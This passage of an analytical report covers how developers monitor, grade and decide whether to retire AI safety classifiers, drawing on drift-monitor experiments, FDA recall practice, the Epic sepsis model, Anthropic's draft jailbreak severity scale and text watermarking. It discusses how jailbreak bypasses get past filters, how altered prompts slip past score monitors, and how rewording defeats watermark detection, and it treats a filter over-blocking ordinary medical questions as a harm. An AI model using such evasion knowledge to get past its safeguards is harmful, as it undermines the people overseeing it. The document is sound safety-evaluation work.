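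The decline was also abrupt. Noise below 0.01 reduced ROC-AUC by less than 5%, while noise above 0.02 made the classifier nearly useless. If real updates have a similar effect, a classifier that still works after several updates could fail after the next one.

A simulated shift can show that a type of failure is possible and that a particular monitor would miss it, but not how often real updates cause it. Sahoo and colleagues list the size of the drift in real updates as an open question. They say their simulated noise turns a representation by about one degree, but their formula adds the noise separately to each of 896 dimensions. The combined noise is about 0.6 of the representation's length, which would turn it by about 30 degrees. They also report that performance collapses when every representation moves in the same direction, which is surprising because such a shift should change all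 the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order almost intact.

The recommendation to retest with labelled data at every model update is still sound, because retesting takes little effort compared with the harm an undetected failure could do. Developers of classifiers that use a model's internal representations have the most reason to follow it.

Leong tested a monitor that compares the whole distribution of a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with that of its scores on an initial batch of harmless prompts. It raises an alarm when the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic) becomes too wide. The experiment covered four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, and five kinds of change. Each of the 800 runs consisted of 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different collection.

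In 86.8% of runs, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 scores, the alarm came after about 40 of the new prompts on average. The false alarm rate ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier. These figures come from a repeat of all 800 runs, which Leong did after finding two errors in the detection code. The corrections changed the detection rate by only 0.2 percentage points.

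Leong states that the experiment behind the 86.8% measures detection of a constructed change in scores, not of lost accuracy, so the figure is not the share of failing classifiers that the monitor would catch. The new prompts were mostly harmful and the old ones were harmless, so even a classifier that worked perfectly would have given the new ones higher scores and set off the alarm. Missing a real failure is worse for safety than a false alarm. In a smaller test with 22 prompts altered to fool one of the classifiers, the monitor on that classifier's own scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs, because most of the altered prompts got scores similar to those of harmless ones.

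Ordinary variety in harmless traffic also increased false alarms. When Leong mixed in creative writing, code and long conversations, one classifier's false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. A developer that sets such a classifier's threshold using the data it was trained on should expect many false alarms after release.

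### A correction that failed silently

Leong also tested an automatic correction that follows the alarm. The system produces a set of plausible labels for each case. If the set contains both labels or neither, the system is uncertain and passes the case on instead of giving a single label. The target is for the set to contain the true label 90% of the time. This rate is called coverage.

To keep coverage near 90% after a change, the system has to use old examples that resemble the new traffic. It trains a small model to tell old traffic from new, then gives more weight to old examples that look new. This step failed for three of the four classifiers. The small model separated old from new perfectly, so no old example counted as similar to the new traffic and all of them got the minimum weight. Because the weights were equal, the correction had almost no effect, and the system showed no error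 message.

Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions before this step partly helped. On a set of real bypass prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. Leong did not measure whether compression helped with the other kinds of change, and with 64 dimensions the ShieldGemma version collapsed again. The test was unusually severe, because all the old examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful. A developer that uses such a correction should monitor the weights and raise an alarm if they become nearly equal.

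Leong's tests of the cumulative sum chart are less conclusive. In a simulation, the chart detected a steady 4% of shifted prompts after about 930 prompts, whereas the first monitor needed 20% to detect them reliably. But on the varied harmless traffic, one run gave a false alarm rate near 100%, and another run of nominally the same experiment gave 6.6%. Leong does not reconcile the two results or claim that the chart is reliable on that traffic. These charts tracked raw scores on live traffic. A chart of planted cases with known answers avoids that particular problem because changes in what ordinary users write do not affect it.

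Newer methods try to separate harmless changes from harmful ones. *WATCH*, proposed in 2025, adapts to mild shifts and is designed to raise an alarm quickly on harmful ones while controlling false alarms. Most methods that track the error rate still need some labels, a limitation acknowledged in the documentation for MAPIE, a software library for measuring the uncertainty of predictions. Score monitoring is best used to decide when to run extra labelled tests. It is too weak on its own to justify withdrawing a classifier, and the absence of an alarm is not evidence that the classifier still works.

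### What the FDA has asked device makers

The FDA is working on the same problem for medical AI. On September 30, 2025, it asked for practical ways to measure how AI-enabled medical devices perform in use, according to Covington's *FDA Requests Public Comment on Real-World Evaluation of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025). The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) says that developers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which cannot predict behavior in changing conditions. The agency asks what should trigger a closer evaluation, how makers define and respond to a decline in performance, and how they divide the work between human experts and automated monitoring.

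The comment period closed on December 1, 2025. The FDA said its request was neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy, and it has not turned the request into requirements. Draft guidance from January 2025 recommends that makers generally have a plan for monitoring performance after release, according to HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*. But a review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, a 2025 position paper, found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had such a plan.

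The FDA returned to monitoring on August 18, 2026, in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper limited to generative AI. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the monitoring suggested in the paper includes repeated benchmark tests, clinician review of sampled outputs, and checks for declining performance. These methods correspond closely to planted cases, human review and the running chart. Lenz, a specialist in device regulation, adds that the FDA may need new legal powers to require them.

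According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA also asks how device makers can detect updates to AI models they license from other companies. It raises the possibility of accepting more uncertainty before release in return for strong monitoring afterwards. Developers of safety classifiers already make that exchange whenever they release a filter quickly and promise to improve it. The exchange is reasonable only if the monitoring can find what the classifier misses. Lenz notes that the FDA has in practice been reluctant to accept this exchange for devices.

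Comments on the paper closed on October 19, 2026. A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the paper would inform future guidance, and Covington expects that guidance could take months or years. Classifier developers have one advantage over device makers, because they can send a filter 500 harmful requests whenever they like, whereas a hospital cannot produce 500 patients with a dangerous illness to test an alert.

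### The Epic sepsis alert

A case from medicine shows what outside testing can reveal. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for electronic health records, released a model to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan's health system published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays.

The Epic sepsis model had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12% at standard alert thresholds, figures that *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* repeats in explaining its own later test in two Houston emergency departments. In that earlier evaluation, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were both identified by the model and not treated promptly with antibiotics by clinicians.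 The 7% figure is the most informative because it measures what the alerts added to ordinary care, just as comparing a safety classifier with the unfiltered model measures what the classifier adds.

The model's ROC-AUC at Michigan was 63%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later combined the Michigan results with others, covering 922,754 cases, and found 65%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

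Part of the gap arose because Epic and the Michigan researchers defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers explains that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the Michigan team considered imprecise. The two sides also disagreed about when sepsis begins, which matters because a warning is of little use once doctors have recognized the illness. A developer and an outside tester could likewise disagree about a classifier if they use different rules for what counts as a harmful request, which is a reason to include those rules in the written claim.

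Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals could adjust to their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, including Michigan's. Its ROC-AUC ranged from 82% to 92%, compared with 65% to 84% for the old version, which kept running in the background without sending alerts. Classifier developers can also run one version silently alongside another to compare them on live traffic, although they still need labels to tell which version is right.

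The new version performed better at some health systems than at others. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one health system had to set the threshold at 14 and another at 37, on a scale from 0 to 100. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged visits involved sepsis. A threshold chosen by somebody else may likewise be wrong for a customer's traffic, so a customer should test a hosted filter on its own traffic before adopting it.

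A classifier's measured performance also depends on the unit of measurement. At Michigan, Wong and colleagues found a ROC-AUC of 82% when they scored each hospital visit once, and 72% when they scored every prediction made during the stay. Many researchers evaluate such models per patient, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint. Because the choice of unit can make a tool look good or mediocre on the same data, a developer should choose it before seeing the results.

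The original model stayed in use long after the 2021 findings. All four health systems used it for their alerts until they switched to the new version, and Michigan's data on the new version begin only in November 2024. According to Epic, more than 100 organizations were still using the original model in August 2025.

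## Judging how serious a failure is

After detecting a failure, a developer has to decide how serious it is. Every safety classifier misses some harmful requests and blocks some harmless ones, so a single error is weak evidence that a classifier should be retired. Without an agreed scale of severity, a developer can dismiss any failure as trivial, and a critic can treat the same failure as proof that the classifier should be retired.

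In June 2026, Amazon's researchers found a bypass of Fable 5. The US government considered it serious enough to restrict the model, but Anthropic considered it minor because several less capable models could find the same software vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the bypass's one demonstration of how to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic concluded that developers had no agreed standard for deciding which bypasses to fix first, and that governments had none for deciding when to act.

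The developer should judge how serious the failure is before discussing how to respond. A team that first considers the downsides of withdrawing a classifier will be tempted to conclude that the failure is minor.

### The FDA's three recall classes

When a medical device on the market violates the law, its maker usually starts the recall, and the FDA then assigns the recall to one of three classes. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, define these classes.

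| Class | What using the product, or being exposed to it, could do |
|---|---|
| I | There is a reasonable probability of "serious adverse health consequences or death" |
| II | It may cause temporary or medically reversible harm, or the probability of serious harm is remote |
| III | It is not likely to cause any harm to health |

The FDA calls the maker's action a "market withdrawal" if the violation is minor or there is none. The term is confusing here because it describes the mildest case but sounds like the most drastic response.

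The company carries out the recall, but the FDA decides its class. Under the July 2021 edition of the FDA's *Regulatory Procedures Manual*, a committee of FDA specialists normally has two working days to assess the hazard. A separate recall unit then assigns the class. It can assign Class II or III without management review, but Class I needs a senior official's approval. If the FDA has already assessed much the same defect in a similar product, the committee can reuse that assessment, which helps keep classifications consistent.

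The rule reproduced in FindLaw's *Health hazard evaluation and recall classification* requires the FDA to consider how serious the harm would be, how likely it is, and its immediate and long-term consequences. On a worksheet, an FDA committee chooses a severity, from no harm through temporary harm and permanent damage to a threat to life, and a likelihood, from "unlikely" to "every time". The committee also has to name the people most at risk, such as infants or surgical patients, and record whether anyone has already been harmed and whether users could easily notice the problem. The worksheet has no formula for combining the answers, so the committee has to explain its reasoning.

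The phrase "reasonable probability" separates Class I from Class II recalls, but the regulations do not define it. For recalls that the FDA itself orders, the manual defines it as more likely than not. The committee must also reassess the hazard when new evidence of injuries arrives, and at least every two weeks if evidence keeps arriving.

### How the FDA graded a blood lead test

On July 1, 2021, the FDA announced that Magellan Diagnostics was recalling three versions of its LeadCare blood lead tests because of a significant risk of falsely low results. The FDA's *Magellan Diagnostics Recalls Blood Lead Tests* lists the affected batches, sold from October 2020 to June 2021, and places the recall in Class I. In an alert, the CDC (2021), the US public health agency, told laboratories to stop using those batches and set aside their remaining stock.

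A falsely low result can make a child with lead poisoning appear healthy, so nobody looks for the source of the lead. Clinical Lab Products, a trade publication, listed slower growth, lower IQ and behavior problems as possible harms. Young children and pregnant people were most at risk, and exposure during pregnancy can also harm the baby.

Magellan and the FDA extended the recall in October 2021 to tests sold up to that August. The recall remained in Class I even though no replacement was available, according to the American Hospital Association's *LeadCare blood lead tests recall expanded due to risk of falsely low results* (2021). The FDA's worksheet puts possible shortages in a separate assessment, which should not affect the hazard grade. The manual is not entirely consistent, because its guidance on consequences also covers the availability of other treatments. The separation is still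 useful for classifier developers, because the lack of a replacement is a reason to plan a withdrawal carefully but does not make the failure less serious.

In March 2026 Magellan reported the opposite error. Customers were getting unexpectedly high results when they collected blood with certain devices from other companies. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Magellan Diagnostics LeadCare Ultra Blood Lead Test Kit* (2026) lists delays and unnecessary further testing as the likely consequences. Magellan warned customers and left the product on the market.

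A recall's class depends on what people do with a wrong result, so false alarms can belong in Class I and misses in Class II. Medtech Insight's *FDA Clarifies Software Link In Abbott COVID-19 Lab Test Recall* reports that the FDA put Abbott's recall of COVID-19 tests in Class I because of possible false positives. A false positive for an infection can delay treatment of the patient's real illness. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall BIOFIRE Respiratory Panel 2.1 (RP2.1)* (2026) concerns a test with an increase in false negatives. A classifier's developer likewise needs to know what happens after a wrong label.

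### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity draft

In early July 2026, Anthropic published Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), a draft scale for AI safeguards. It developed the draft with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity program. The scale grades each bypass individually, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. A grader scores the bypass on four axes.

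| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the bypass take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack does it work on? | A single vulnerability | Many different tasks |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
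| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker obtain the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in prompting AI models. A bypass can therefore be hard to perform but still very valuable to an expert. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work.

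The grader adds the four scores to get an initial level, then can use judgment to raise it but never to lower it. Anthropic gives three example reasons to raise it: the bypass has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer cannot fix the bypass soon; or the bypass becomes worse when combined with other known ones. These exceptions matter because the total can understate a narrow danger. For example, a secret technique that works on only one vulnerability gets no points for breadth or discoverability, even if that vulnerability is in software that hospitals everywhere use.

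If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the bypass gets CJS-0. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, gives examples from both ends of the scale. A public prompt that disables a model's safety behavior across many kinds of attack is CJS-4, while a bypass that produces a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

The ban on lowering the level stops a developer from explaining away an inconvenient total, but its protection is limited because the four scores are also judgments. A grader who changes the capability gain score from one to zero ends the scoring, however broad, easy and well known the technique is. An outside reviewer who has time to check only one score should therefore check capability gain. The draft also leaves unclear whether judgment can raise the level of a bypass whose scoring stopped at zero.

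### Why the same behavior can get a different grade

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software used in a huge number of Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards that month and got it to find the flaw when no other tool could, the bypass would have given attackers something new and would get a serious grade. If someone bypasses a model today and it finds the same flaw, the grade is CJS-0, because every scanner already detects Log4Shell.

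Anthropic grades failures this way mainly because it thinks a bypass matters to the extent that it gives attackers abilities they would otherwise lack. It also argues that finding vulnerabilities helps defenders more than attackers, since defenders need to know what to fix. If many available models can find a flaw, blocking one more does little to stop an attack and makes the defenders' work harder. The Amazon bypass fits this reasoning, since attackers could have gotten the same results from weaker models.

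The reasoning is sound for a single bypass, but it depends on which tools count as available. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry body whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, called the choice of baseline an open question. Suppose two rival models have the same dangerous ability and each has a known bypass. Each developer can grade its own bypass as zero because the other's model is available. Neither then has a reason to fix its bypass, although attackers would lose the ability if both did. A better baseline would include only what would remain available if every developer fixed its bypasses, such as public scanners and models that people have already downloaded.

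A zero can also be accurate for the example but understate the wider problem, because a technique first seen producing a tutorial-level attack may work on more dangerous requests too. Before accepting a zero, the developer should spend a day or two trying the technique on requests across the whole field. It should also test the technique again when it upgrades the guarded model, because the new model may have abilities that no public tool offers.

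Grades can also rise when a bypass becomes easier to discover. A bypass that a trusted researcher reports in confidence scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score if it leaks. The developer needs to date each grade and revise it when the facts change, as the FDA's committee does.

### What the draft does not cover

The draft applies only to cybersecurity and has no examples or scores for biological or chemical weapons, where a bypass could do more damage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the draft in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026), but they want other developers to join the work and extend it to other catastrophic risks. Anthropic describes the framework as an early draft and has invited criticism. Amazon, Microsoft and Google helped write it, but that does not commit them to using it to grade their own bypasses.

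The companies that wrote the scale would also be grading themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand attack. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for several developers, and reports that the developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting researchers appeal to an independent expert. A developer that overruled the expert would need approval from its leadership and would have to include the case in published totals. Later, an outside organization would do the grading.

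Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* raises the same concern and compares the draft to software vendors scoring flaws in their own products. It favors moving the work to an independent body such as OWASP, a software security nonprofit that is developing its own scale for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author and a representative of Anthropic are both founding members of that project.

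The same article cites CVSS, the software industry's 0-to-10 scale for rating vulnerabilities, as a warning. For years US federal agencies set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, which do not show whether attackers are using a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed. The government's cybersecurity agency has since replaced that approach. The Anthropic draft has a similar weakness. A bypass technique gets the same four scores in a customer service chatbot as in an agent that can change a company's live systems, where it is far more dangerous. None of the axes records whether attackers are already using the technique, although Anthropic mentions active use when describing the most severe cases. The FDA's committee starts with the equivalent question of whether anyone has already been hurt.

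The largest gap for retirement decisions is that the draft offers a way to grade only techniques. It offers no way to grade a filter that gradually gets worse or one that blocks too much, because neither failure involves a technique.

### Three failures on both scales

Three hypothetical failures show how much this matters. The grader can use the FDA's classes only by reading "health consequences" as harm to people in general.

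In the first case, a user finds an odd wording that gets one request past a cybersecurity filter. The model then explains a flaw that free scanners detect, and further tests show that the wording works on nothing else. The draft rates this failure CJS-0. On the FDA's scale it is Class III at most, because harm is unlikely. The two ratings agree, and the developer can add the wording to its next round of training data.

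In the second case, the sensitivity of a filter against malicious software falls from 95% to 80%. At the base rate in the earlier examples, it now misses 20 harmful requests per million instead of five. The draft has no grade for this. A grader could count ordinary wording as a public, easy-to-use technique, but the grade still wouldn't reflect how many requests get through.

Developers can use the FDA's classes to grade the decline, but the grade depends on how long the decline lasts. Suppose the service receives a million requests a day and each additional miss has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to serious harm. After *n* additional misses, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.999^*n*.

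| Time before repair | Additional misses | Chance of at least one serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 15 | 1.5% |
| 30 days | 450 | 36% |
| 47 days | 705 | 51% |

After one day the probability is remote, which points to Class II. After 47 days serious harm is more likely than not, which meets even the strict definition of Class I. The probability after 30 days falls between "remote" and "more likely than not", a case the FDA's definitions do not settle. A careful developer would treat it as Class I, because it could be certain of serious harm only after someone had been hurt. The one in 1,000 figure is a guess, and a real developer would have to guess too, so it should write down its estimate and repeat the calculation with a figure ten times higher. Here, that would raise the chance of serious harm to about 14% on the first day and past one half on the fifth.

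In the third case, a new version of a biology filter blocks 2,000 ordinary medical questions a day, such as whether two common medicines are safe to take together. The draft has no grade for this either, since nobody has bypassed anything. On the FDA's scale it is probably Class II, because most people will notice the refusal and lose only a few minutes looking elsewhere. But someone asking about an overdose may not have time to do that, and if the filter regularly blocks urgent questions, the failure could belong in Class I. If a less capable model answers the blocked questions correctly, the failure drops to Class III.

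| Failure | Cyber Jailbreak Severity | FDA classes, adapted |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow bypass with no gain to the attacker | CJS-0 | Class III at most |
| Sensitivity falls from 95% to 80% | No grade | Class II at first, Class I if it lasts a month |
| Ordinary medical questions blocked | No grade | Probably Class II; higher if urgent questions go unanswered, lower if another model answers them |

The FDA's classes cover more kinds of failure, but Class I, the most serious, includes both a defect that could kill one patient and a defect that could kill thousands. That may be adequate for a blood test, but a filter against biological weapons needs at least one higher class. The Anthropic draft separates serious cases better, because each level represents a large increase in danger.

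A developer can combine the two by grading every failure on the FDA's questions: how bad the harm would be, how likely it is and who would suffer it. For a bypass, the four axes help to answer the first two questions. The grade should account for what attackers can already do elsewhere, because that changes how much harm the failure adds. The developer should wait until it chooses a response to weigh what users would lose if the classifier or the model went out of service. Someone outside the team that built the classifier should grade the failure and write down the reasons, so that a later reviewer can tell whether new evidence or pressure from the product team changed the grade.

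## Choosing between repair, restriction and withdrawal

How a developer should respond to an underperforming classifier depends on the alternatives as well as on how serious the failure is. It may be worth keeping a filter that misses 40% of harmful requests if nothing better exists, but immediately replacing one that misses 10% if a better filter is available.

### Comparing expected harms

A filter earns its place if the harm it prevents exceeds the harm and expense it causes. It blocks harmless requests and costs money to run. It can also cause false reassurance, which means that people drop other checks because they trust the filter. In symbols, the developer should keep the filter if

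*N* × *b* × *s* × *H* > *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* × *C* + *R* + *T*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *N* | Number of requests in the period |
| *b* | Base rate |
| *s* | Sensitivity |
| *f* | False positive rate |
| *H* | Average harm from a harmful request that this filter lets through, allowing for the chance that another safeguard stops it |
| *C* | Average cost of wrongly flagging a harmless request |
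| *R* | Cost of running the filter |
| *T* | Extra harm from false reassurance |

All the terms need a common unit, and money is the simplest.

Suppose the sensitivity of a cybersecurity filter has fallen to 60%. As in the earlier examples, 100 requests in every million are harmful, and the filter wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. One harmful request in 1,000 leads to an attack that costs $1 million, so *H* is $1,000. A wrong flag costs the user about $1, because a weaker model answers instead. Running the filter costs $2,000 per million requests. Account reviewers trust the filter, so they overlook five harmful requests they would otherwise have stopped, which adds $5,000.

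The filter catches 60 harmful requests and prevents $60,000 of harm. Its costs total about $12,000, including about $5,000 from wrong flags. The developer should keep it, at least if the only alternative is to have no filter.

Suppose a second filter has the same error rates, base rate and running cost, but detects requests for fake product reviews. If each fake review does $20 of harm, the filter prevents $1,200 of harm per million requests, while its wrong flags still cost about $5,000. The developer should therefore retire it. The two filters are equally accurate, so a rule such as "retire any filter below 70% sensitivity" would give the wrong result for one of them.

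*H*, the harm each request would cause, is the least certain number in the calculation because it is always partly a guess. The developer can much more easily judge whether *H* is above the filter's break-even point than estimate it exactly. After allowing for false reassurance, the cybersecurity filter stops 55 harmful requests for $7,000, so it is worth having if each would cause more than about $127 of harm.

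The break-even figure is less helpful for biological weapons. If an epidemic would cost $1 trillion, the same filter would pay for itself even if only one in eight billion harmful requests led to an epidemic. By that reasoning, almost any biology filter is worth keeping, however badly it works and however many people it blocks. To get a useful answer, the developer has to compare the filter with the alternatives.

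### Choosing the right alternative

The most common mistake is probably to compare a failing filter with no filter at all when the developer would be unwilling to run the model unfiltered.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first model in its strongest class, only to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. It hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards could reliably prevent misuse, and it released Fable 5 when it judged that they could. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says of a later version that strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards are what allow the company to make Fable available to all users. If safeguards like these fail, the case for general release no longer holds, and the alternative to relying on the failing filter is to restrict the model.

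Suppose the developer of the cybersecurity filter with 60% sensitivity sent every computer security question from an unvetted account to a less capable model. Out of every million requests, about 20,000 harmless ones would get a weaker answer, and five harmful ones disguised as something else would still get through. Alternatively, the developer could suspend the model, leaving all users with the weaker one.

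| Option | Harmful requests that succeed | Harm from them | Other costs | Total per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model unfiltered | 100 | $100,000 | None | $100,000 |
| Keep the failing filter | 45 | $45,000 | $7,000 | $52,000 |
| Restrict the topic to vetted accounts | 5 | $5,000 | $22,000 | $27,000 |
| Suspend the model | 0 | None | About $1,000,000 | About $1,000,000 |

The failing filter saves $48,000 compared with having no filter, and restricting the topic would save another $25,000. A team that compares only the first two rows will miss the second saving and keep the filter. Retiring the filter without changing anything else is a worse mistake, because it puts the team in the first row and loses the $48,000.

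The ranking depends on how dangerous the topic is. Suspending the model would become the best choice if the average harm per successful request exceeded about $196,000, because even five successful requests would then cost more than the suspension.

Restriction also has a weakness, because it depends on a classifier to recognize the topic. A topic classifier is easier to build than one that has to distinguish attack from defense. But a disguise that gets past the failing filter may also get past the topic classifier, and then far more than five harmful requests would get through. The developer should test for this before relying on the restriction. If the topic classifier fails, the remaining options are to limit the whole model to vetted accounts or to suspend it.

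When the developer sets its withdrawal criteria before release, it should also record whether it would release the model without the filter.

### Whether a weak filter is worth keeping

The best argument for keeping a weak filter is that it is rarely the only safeguard. Suppose a service has three safeguards, each of which stops 60% of the harmful requests that reach it. Only 6.4% get past all three. If the developer removes one for its poor score, 16% get past the other two, two and a half times as many.

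A filter that misses many individual requests can still be fairly effective at stopping people who need several answers. Someone who needs ten answers for a harmful project would get all ten past a filter with 60% sensitivity only about once in 10,000 attempts. Each flag also gives staff a reason to review the account. Anthropic relies partly on this effect. It aims to make the bypasses it cannot prevent take enough time and effort that it can detect them before people use them at scale.

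Both calculations assume that the misses are independent. That is as doubtful here as it was for two models checking the same traffic, because a person with a working bypass may get all ten answers without being flagged.

The best argument for removing a filter is that it can give staff false reassurance. Suppose staff would stop 80% of harmful requests without a filter, so 20% succeed. The developer then adds a filter, and the staff become less careful. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeed.

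| Share of remaining harmful requests that staff stop | With a filter of 60% sensitivity | With a filter of 20% sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (as careful as before) | 8% | 16% |
| 75% | 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 20% | 40% |
| 40% | 24% | 48% |

The 60% filter does no good if the staff's rate falls from 80% to 50%, and below 50% the service is less safe than it was with no filter. It takes less trust to cancel the benefit of a weaker filter. For the 20% filter, a fall from 80% to 75% is enough. In general, if the filter stops a share *s* of harmful requests, and staff stop a share *c*₀ of harmful requests without the filter and *c*₁ of the remaining ones with it, the filter reduces harm only if (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*₁) is smaller than 1 − *c*₀.

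This argument is often made without evidence, and so is the argument about layers. A developer can test both.

The developer can measure what the filter adds by sending harmful requests to a test copy of the service, once with the filter on and once with it off. Removing the filter loses little protection if the model and the other safeguards stop nearly everything it stops. But if many more requests succeed with the filter off, it is adding substantial protection, even if its own sensitivity looks poor.

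The developer can measure false reassurance by randomly dividing reviewers into two groups and giving both the same planted cases. It tells one group that a filter has already screened the cases and tells the other that nothing has. With 400 cases in each group, it could measure the difference in catch rates to within about six percentage points. If reviewers stopped 80% of harmful requests without the filter and 70% with it, a filter with 60% sensitivity would still cut the share of harmful requests that get through from 20% to 12%, so the developer should keep the filter.

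The decision is harder for a hosted or downloadable filter because the developer cannot see other companies' checks. The developer can ask customers whether and when they removed or reduced any checks after adopting the filter. Customers who replaced a whole review team with the filter are at much greater risk than those who added it to an existing team, and they need the most time to rebuild their checks if the filter is withdrawn.

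### OpenAI's detector of AI-written text

OpenAI's text detector is a simpler case because no model depended on it. The right comparison really was between the tool and no tool.

Suppose teachers run the detector, with its 26% sensitivity and 9% false positive rate, on 1,000 essays, 200 of which are AI-written.

| | AI-written | Written by students | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 52 | 72 | 124 |
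| Not flagged | 148 | 728 | 876 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tool produces 52 correct flags and 72 false accusations, so its positive predictive value is 42%. A clean result is even less informative, since it lowers the teacher's estimate of the chance that an essay was AI-written only from 20% to 17%. A teacher who stopped reading closely because the tool had found nothing would lose a useful check and gain almost no information.

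Leaving aside running costs and false reassurance, the tool was worth keeping only if an undetected AI essay did at least 1.4 times as much harm as a false accusation (72 false accusations divided by 52 AI essays caught). Few schools would weigh the harms that way, because a false accusation can get an honest student punished. Most flags would have been right only where more than about 26% of essays were AI-written, and even then nearly half might be wrong.

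These conclusions follow from figures that OpenAI published on January 31, 2023, the day it released the tool. OpenAI tested the tool on a "challenge set" of English texts that may have been harder to classify than ordinary essays, so it may have done somewhat better in class. But it may also have done worse, since OpenAI warned that it was very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters and could be extremely confident in a wrong answer about unfamiliar kinds of writing. There was no easy repair, because OpenAI had already set the threshold to keep false positives low, and raising it further would have reduced the share of AI-written text the tool caught to below 26%.

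The note announcing the withdrawal in July contains no new measurement, so OpenAI could have made the same decision in January.

OpenAI released the tool to get feedback on whether imperfect detectors were useful, and it told people not to use this one as their main basis for a decision. That would have been a sound plan for a trial among researchers or volunteer teachers. But in a public release, the tool's errors harmed students who had not agreed to take part, and OpenAI could not make teachers follow its advice.

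OpenAI has since shifted from guessing who wrote a text to marking what its own models produce. By 2025 it had developed a watermark for text, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies, reports that OpenAI had held it back because of tampering and because it might stigmatize non-native English speakers. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced invisible watermarks for images in May, and a July update extended them to audio.

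Text followed in October, because the EU's AI Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) describes text watermarking and detection as early technologies with "significant limitations". Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that OpenAI planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU within weeks, while business customers anywhere could turn the watermark on for some models. At a target false positive rate of 1%, the new detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token ones. It did substantially worse on mathematics, which allows less freedom in word choice. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%.

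Applied to the same 1,000 essays, those rates would give the following results.

| Detector | AI essays flagged, out of 200 | Honest essays flagged, out of 800 | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 detector | 52 | 72 | 42% |
| Watermark detector, short unedited passages | 160 | 8 | 95% |
| Watermark detector, a quarter of the words changed | 34 | 8 | 81% |

The comparison overstates how well the watermark works, because it assumes that all 200 AI essays came from OpenAI models with the watermark switched on. The detector cannot recognize text from other companies' models or unmarked text from OpenAI's own. Watermarks also create a new risk of unfair accusations. Anthropic is adding one to Claude's text too, and it told users that the mark can appear even when the ideas or the text came from elsewhere, according to the Australian publication Information Age. A student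 who wrote an essay and asked a model to correct the grammar might therefore hand in marked text.

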